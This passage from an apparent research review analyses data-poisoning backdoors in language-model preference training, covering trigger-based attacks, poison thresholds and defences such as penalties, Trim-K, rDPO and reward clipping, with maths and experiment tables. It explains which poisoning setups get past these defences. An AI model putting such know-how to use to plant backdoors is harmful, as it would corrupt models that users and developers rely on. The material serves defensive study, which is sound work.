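The content of the clean data matters more than the amount. Souly and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They increased only the harmless data, from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The local contamination rate among harmful requests therefore stayed at one half, so the experiment showed only that unrelated data don't dilute the poison.

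A small amount of related data can have a much larger effect. After GPT-3.5 had learned the German backdoor from datasets of 10,000 examples, Souly and colleagues trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30%. They may have been more effective because the model saw them after the poisoned data instead of mixed in with it.

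The order of training examples affects the attack even when the harmless examples are unrelated to the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later harmless examples eventually reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Manoj and Blum's theorem can't explain this, because a model that fits every example exactly would still fit the early poisoned ones.

### The missing test on preference data

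Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and learning by imitation, but not preference training. They point out that earlier attacks on preference data left open whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. No published study seems to have settled this since.

Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts appears to contradict the results of Souly and colleagues. (Rando is an author of both papers.)

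But their comparison of two passes of PPO at 3% poison with one pass at 5% doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the share of the data that was poisoned. In the 3% attack the model saw about 1,275 triggered prompts twice, while in the 5% attack it saw about 2,130 different ones once. The reward model in the stronger 5% attack had also learned from more false labels, so both the number and the share were higher.

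A direct test would need only the same public dataset and three versions of the reward model:

| Training pairs | False labels | Poison rate in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 212 | 0.5% |
| 4,250 | 212 | 5% |
| 4,250 | 21 | 0.5% |

The first model should be about as vulnerable as the second if the number of poisoned pairs determines vulnerability, and about as vulnerable as the third if their share does. Each version would need several training runs. The experiment would also need a clean model trained on each amount of data for comparison, because a reward model trained on only 4,250 pairs would be less accurate even without poison.

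If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons rather than their share of the data, large developers would get no protection from collecting more honest data on other subjects.

### Capacity and model size

A model's parameter count can be a poor measure of its spare capacity. The three-term function can hold a backdoor even though only two of its parameters affect which response it ranks higher. A reward function of the form f(x) + g(y), in which one network takes only the prompt x and another takes only the response y, couldn't reverse its ranking of two responses when a trigger appears in the prompt, even with a trillion parameters. The f(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when their scores are compared.

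Experiments on model size give no consistent answer:

- Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues found no steady trend across 22 models.
- *The 'Sure' Trap* reports about the same threshold for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.
- *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the training data of reasoning models, found that larger models were easier to attack.
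- *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned 5% of the examples used to train tool-using models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and reports a success rate of 99.6%.

Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bowen and colleagues, which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the dilution of poison in larger training sets. If so, the threshold would stay near a constant number of poisoned examples, even though clean data weaken the poison slightly.

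The lack of a clear trend fits Manoj and Blum's theory, in which one spare dimension is enough for a backdoor. Even the smallest of these language models probably has that much room, so a larger size wouldn't make an impossible attack possible. But these experiments are poor evidence that capacity matters, because none includes a model with too little capacity, and models of different sizes also differ in what they learned before the poisoning.

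The product-review experiment, where a linear model withstood about twice as much poison as a neural network, comes closest to such a comparison. That attack used no trigger, so it didn't test memorization capacity as Manoj and Blum define it.

An experiment could isolate the effect of capacity by controlling which interactions a reward model can learn. Researchers would remove the trigger from each prompt and use a frozen language model to turn the prompt and response into a fixed list of features. The reward would be a weighted sum of those features plus k terms that each multiply a feature by t, a trigger indicator that is zero on ordinary prompts. Every version could therefore fit the honest data equally well. Versions with small k could receive extra parameters that depend only on the prompt, which would equalise the parameter counts without changing which response the model prefers.

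With k = 0, algebra guarantees that the trigger has no effect, so only the results for larger k would be informative. If one feature is a good overall measure of quality, a single interaction with it should be enough for a backdoor, and Manoj and Blum's theory gives no reason to expect the threshold to keep falling after that. If it did keep falling, the advantage of larger models would have to come from something else, such as how quickly they learn from a few examples. The threshold might also rise, because a model with many interactions could fit a few hundred poisoned pairs without learning a reversal that works on new prompts.

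## Guarantees that bound how far the learned function can move

An attack can at most reverse a ranking, but a reward model's margins have no such limit. If an attacker supplies every label on triggered prompts, the training loss keeps falling as the margin on those prompts becomes more negative, so the data place no bound on how negative it can get.

The size of the margin matters once a developer trains a language model on the rewards. By the KL formula given earlier, with β at 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 for a harmful answer multiplies its odds by about 7, and an advantage of 5 multiplies them by about 22,000.

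A limit on how far poisoned labels can shift a margin would also limit which preferences they can reverse. If they can shift a margin by at most 0.5, they can't reverse any honest preference with a margin above 0.5.

### A penalty on the trigger's coefficient

A penalty on large parameters is the simplest way to get such a limit. Suppose honest labels hold the margin at a on ordinary prompts. On triggered prompts the margin is a + b, where b is a coefficient that only the trigger brings into play. An attacker supplies a share ε of all the pairs, every one with the trigger and a wrong label, and the developer penalises the square of b. Training then chooses b to minimise

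ε × log(1 + exp(a + b)) + (λ/2) × b²

The slope of this function is ε × σ(a + b) + λb. The preference is about to reverse when b = −a, and there the slope is ε/2 − λa. Since the function has a single valley, its lowest point lies beyond the reversal exactly when that slope is positive, which means

ε > 2λa

The table shows the result for an honest margin of 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Poison rate needed for reversal | Margin on triggered prompts at a 0.5% poison rate |
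|---|---|---|
| None | Any rate above 0 | Falls without limit |
| 0.001 | 0.2% of pairs | −0.68 |
| 0.01 | 2% of pairs | 0.67 |

The earlier calculation for a penalised backdoor gave a threshold of 0.44% at λ = 0.001, about twice as high. It was higher because the attacker in that example flipped random labels, so a quarter of the poisoned labels happened to favour the better response, whereas here all of them are wrong.

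The penalty also limits the total movement. At the minimum, |b| = (ε/λ) × σ(a + b), which is always less than ε/λ. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned and λ = 0.01, the margin moves by less than 0.5.

These thresholds assume the trigger affects one coefficient. If it activates m features of equal strength, training can spread the change over m coefficients and move each by only a/m. The total penalty is then m times smaller, and so is the threshold. With 100 such features, the 2% in the table becomes 0.02%. A neural network has many internal features, so a penalty that looks strict for a single coefficient may give little protection.

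### What the penalty costs

Honest data contain rare exceptions too. Some users ask for a deliberately bad answer, such as the worst possible opening line for a novel, and the model should then reverse its usual preference. If a share q of the pairs comes from such prompts, the same calculation applies with q in place of ε, so the model learns the exception only when q exceeds 2λa.

With an honest margin of 1, a dataset of 42,500 pairs would need more than 850 examples of the exception if λ = 0.01, and more than 85 if λ = 0.001.

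Honest annotators also disagree. If only 75% of them choose the deliberately bad answer, their labels push the model half as hard as unanimous labels would at the point where its preference reverses, so reversing that preference takes twice as many examples. An attacker's labels all agree, so a penalty strong enough to stop an attacker with 2% of the labels also stops the model from learning a genuine exception that makes up 3% of them.

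### A cap that exposes an attack

Manoj and Blum prove a related result for linear classifiers with a cap on the length of the weight vector. Memorization capacity counts the false labels a class of models could fit. The cap rules out some of those fits because they need weights that are too large.

Let γ be the distance from the best-placed boundary to the nearest honest input. The learner requires every training example to score at least 1 on the side of its label. On honest data, this takes a weight vector of length 1/γ, and the developer caps the length at that value. The trigger may move an input by at most γ, so it can change the input's score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1.

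An honest input that scored 1 still scores at least 0 after the attacker adds the trigger, but fitting the false label would require a score of −1. No permitted classifier can therefore fit both the honest and the poisoned examples, so the training loss stays above zero. The number of examples of each kind that the proof needs grows with the square of R/γ, where R is the length of the longest input.

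This theorem gives the developer a warning but does not limit the damage. Preference data would set off the same warning even without an attack, because annotators' disagreements already keep the loss above zero.

### Learning from arbitrarily altered comparisons

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume a much stronger attacker than one who only flips labels. The attacker inspects the whole dataset and can change the labels, the features of the responses, or both in up to a share ε of the comparisons.

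The theory covers tasks with H steps, where the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most √d, so each step's reward is bounded. Unaltered labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The method fits the reward weights to the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that are easiest to explain, drops the rest, and repeats with a new selection until the fit stops improving. If the data cover the features well, a robust reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these weights directly. Otherwise, the method collects all the weights that explain the data nearly as well and seeks a policy, or way of acting, that does well even under the least favourable of them.

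The guarantee limits how much reward the learned policy loses compared with a good one. How quickly the loss grows with the poison rate depends on the coverage of the data:

| What the data must cover | Growth with ε | Value at ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.05 |
| The good policy's average features, plus the directions in which its responses vary | √ε | 0.07 |
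| The directions in which the good policy's responses vary | ε^(1/4) for small ε | 0.27 |

The last column leaves out every other factor, and some are large. The √ε bound also contains d^(3/2), which is about 31,600 for 1,000 features. In a task with one step, no policy can lose more than 2√d, or about 63, so the bound is uninformative unless its unstated constants are tiny. The bound for full coverage contains exp(2L), where L is the largest norm of a whole sequence's feature vector. In a task with 100 steps, L can be as large as 10, making this factor about 485 million.

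Full coverage is also hard to achieve with many features. The theorem requires the feature differences to have an average squared component of at least 5ε in every direction. In a one-step task, their average squared length is at most 4. With d features, the average squared component in the least varied direction is therefore at most 4/d, so the poison rate ε can't exceed 0.8/d. With 1,000 features, the theorem covers poisoning of at most 0.08% of comparisons.

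An invented trigger breaks this condition because honest comparisons don't vary at all in the direction that represents it. The weaker conditions can still hold if the trigger never appears when the good policy is in ordinary use, but the guarantee then covers average reward on ordinary prompts, which a backdoor doesn't change.

Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world with linear rewards. They leave nonlinear rewards and the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

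### Correcting for random flips

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assume that labels flip at random. Their method, rDPO, corrects the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. If f is the assumed flip rate and z is the margin in favour of the recorded choice, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − f) × loss(z) − f × loss(−z) ] / (1 − 2f)

This magnifies sampling noise by a factor of 2.5 if 30% of labels are flipped and by 50 if 49% are. Suh and colleagues' correction for adversaries who vote independently also magnifies sampling noise.

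Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on generating film reviews with a given sentiment and on Anthropic's preference data. In both tests, it was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and other existing methods for handling them.

Against a backdoor, however, the correction removes a natural brake. Since loss(−z) equals loss(z) + z, the corrected loss can also be written as

loss(z) − [ f / (1 − 2f) ] × z

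With the ordinary loss, a label's gradient shrinks as the model learns the label, but the extra term's gradient stays the same size however large the margin becomes. On ordinary prompts, the gradients from opposing labels offset each other, whereas on triggered prompts all the labels are false and their gradients point the same way.

In the penalty example, the correction lowers the threshold from 2λa to 2λa × (1 − 2f). If a developer sets λ to 0.001 and assumes that 30% of labels are flipped (f = 0.3), the threshold falls from 0.2% to 0.08% of pairs. This helps explain why rDPO barely reduced the damage in Fu and colleagues' experiment with triggers.

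### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defence against deliberate label flips. They study log-linear DPO, the simplified form with fixed features from their earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. In this setting, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector equal to β times the difference between the two responses' features.

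The length of that vector is the pair's impact score. Flipping the label reverses the vector without changing its length, so a developer can calculate every score from the poisoned data before training.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives less weight to those with high scores. In the main experiment, the highest-scoring pair kept about 9% of its normal weight, and the weights rose smoothly to nearly 100% at rank K.

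Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever K labels the attacker flips, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

(K × δ + sum of the K highest scores) / N + K × δ / (N − K)

The part divided by N accounts for the honest information lost in trimming, and the part divided by N − K accounts for false labels among the pairs that remain.

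Suppose two pairs out of 100 have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and the attacker can flip two labels. Without trimming, the worst attack shifts the average gradient by 4/100, or 0.04. After Trim-K removes the two high-scoring pairs, flips among the remaining pairs can shift it by only about 0.01. But losing the information in the removed pairs can add 0.05, so the guaranteed bound is 0.06 in total.

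This holds beyond the example because the formula always adds to the worst case for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. It therefore can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The paper also gives a tighter bound based on the actual effect of the lost pairs, which could be smaller, but a developer would need the clean labels to measure that effect. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

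### How the guarantee weakens with more features

To limit how far the parameters move, the theorem divides the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data resist a change:

parameter shift ≤ gradient bound / (β² × c × v)

Here v is how much the remaining feature differences vary in the direction where they vary least, and c is the smallest value of σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)) that any remaining pair can reach during training. That product falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it approaches zero as margins grow. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the parameters stay within some distance R of their starting values during training.

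Suppose the attacker flips 1% of the labels, β is 0.1, and every feature difference has the greatest length the theory allows, which is 2. The gradient bound is then about 0.006. The average squared length is 4, so v is at most 4/d for d features, and c is at most 1/4. The theorem therefore allows a parameter shift of at least

0.006 × d / β² ≈ 0.6 × d

With 10 features, the shift is about 6, enough to change a margin by 1.2. With 1,000 features, it is about 600, enough to change a margin by 120. The true bound could be higher, because c is usually below 1/4 and real features vary more in some directions than in others.

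The assumption about R already limits the distance between the two models to 2R, because both stay within R of the same point. A bound of 600 would improve on this only if R were above 300. But at that distance margins could reach 60, and c would be so close to zero that the bound would be many orders of magnitude above 600. With 1,000 features, the worst-case guarantee never improves on the 2R limit, but with 10 features it does for R between about 3.4 and 14.

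A trigger creates a further problem, because the poisoned pairs may be the only ones that vary in its direction. If so, halving their number halves both the attacker's push in that direction and the curvature that limits it. The ratio stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't get stronger as the poison rate falls.

Adding a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters helps much more. In the example with 1,000 features, setting λ to 0.001 lowers the bound from about 600 to about 6 + R. The R is there because Yang and colleagues compare the result with a clean model trained without a penalty. If the comparison is with a clean model trained with the same penalty, ordinary DPO already satisfies a simpler limit once training has converged:

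parameter shift ≤ 2β × (share of labels flipped) / λ

This equals 2 in the example, so no margin can move by more than 0.4. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, because the theory caps the length of the whole feature vector, and it doesn't require training to stay in a bounded region. But the limit also applies to honest data, so no honest 1% of the labels could move a margin by more than 0.4 either.

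### Tests of Trim-K

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford preference data and 384 features from a small, frozen text encoder. The attacks flipped 30% of the labels, a rate that Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. The top-impact attack flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack chose flips that would push the model in the opposite direction from clean training.

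The metric is the KL divergence between each model's choices among 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. A value of 0 means the choices are identical.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
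| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against the top-impact attack, but that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose other pairs. Trim-K's result of zero movement without an attack also depends on the assumption that the developer knows there is no attack and removes nothing. Removing 30% of clean data moved the model by 0.018.

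Trim-K alone did worse than no defence against the targeted attack. It removed 42% of the flipped pairs, which lowered the poison rate only from 30% to about 25% of the remaining labels, and the honest pairs it removed were among the most informative. The penalty lowered the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowered it further to 0.118.

The methods built for random noise failed badly against the targeted attack. rDPO was the best method against random flips, but when the flips were targeted, its model ended up nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO's did. Dr. DPO, proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with high loss. Once a model has begun to learn the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them have high loss, so this weighting can favour the attacker. Discarding high-loss examples, a defence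 Wu and colleagues tested on reward models, has the same weakness.

WDPO, a method designed for changes in the population of users, came closest to the clean model under the targeted attack but was furthest from it when there was no attack. In this log-linear setting, WDPO amounts to another penalty on distance from the starting parameters.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the distance from the clean model, averaged over three runs. These numbers can't be compared with those above, because here the models chose between two responses instead of 100.

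| Dataset | DPO, 5% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 30% flipped | DPO with penalty, 30% | Trim-K with penalty, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty again accounted for nearly all the benefit. With 5% flipped, the defended models were at least twice as far from the clean model as the undefended ones, because the penalty changed the model more than the attack did. Most of the attacks on language-model preferences described earlier use 5% or less, so the defence fails on this measure in the range that matters most. But the measure covers ordinary responses. A penalty might still be worth using if it stopped a backdoor, though none of these experiments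 included a trigger.

Choosing K is also difficult. When the attack flipped 20% of labels, the researchers picked the best K using a clean model, which a real developer would not have. Even then, the best choice for Trim-K without a penalty was to remove nothing in eight of nine runs.

In a neural network, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so the scores calculated at the start become outdated and the proofs no longer apply. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a tiny network with 32 inputs and eight hidden units. With 30% of labels flipped, the distance from the clean model was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with a penalty, and 0.115 with a penalty and Trim-K. Trim-K alone raised it to 0.297. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the best distance to 0.106. With 5% flipped, every method with a penalty again did worse than ordinary DPO.

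This network has 272 parameters, compared with 7 billion in Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model.

### Limits already present in ordinary training

Developers already use KL penalties, stop training early and sometimes clip rewards, and these measures might limit how far an attacker can move the model. No published experiment appears to have tested them as defences against poisoned preference labels, but theory and some earlier results suggest how much they could help.

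A KL penalty with coefficient β lets the odds of a harmful answer rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the answer's advantage in reward, so it bounds those odds only if something else bounds Δ. Monitoring the average KL wouldn't reveal a backdoor. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger and the model's KL on those prompts is 10, they add only 0.01 to the average.

DPO has the KL penalty built in, and the evidence is mixed on whether a stronger penalty makes it more robust. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β (a weaker penalty) made models more vulnerable. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that a lower β makes DPO more stable when the data are uncertain, but also that DPO handles flipped labels poorly. In the log-linear theory, lowering β reduces the effect of each flipped label on the gradient. It reduces the effect of unflipped labels in the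 same way, so it doesn't by itself change the share of labels an attacker needs to flip.

Early stopping does limit how far an attack can move the parameters when the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. Each step of gradient descent then adds at most the learning rate times the attacker's shift in the gradient to that distance. With β at 0.1, 1% of labels flipped and a learning rate of 0.25, the attack can move the parameters by at most 2 in 4,000 steps, which matches the limit from a penalty of λ = 0.001. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the damage does too.

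Experiments on neural networks give mixed results on whether shorter training limits poisoning. Longer training helped Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO, but Wang and colleagues' reward model preferred long answers most strongly after a single epoch. Early stopping would also not protect against a trigger that the model learns early.

Reward clipping can limit Δ, which the KL penalty does not. If the developer clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, no answer can have an advantage of more than 2. With β at 0.5, the odds of a harmful answer can then rise at most 55-fold, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18. With β at 0.1, they could rise 485 million-fold, so clipping protects the model only if the KL penalty is also strong.

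Clipping also gives all answers above the upper cut-off the same score, which removes honest distinctions between them. And it doesn't correct a reversed preference. If a poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer at 0.5 and the harmless one at −0.5, clipping leaves both scores unchanged.
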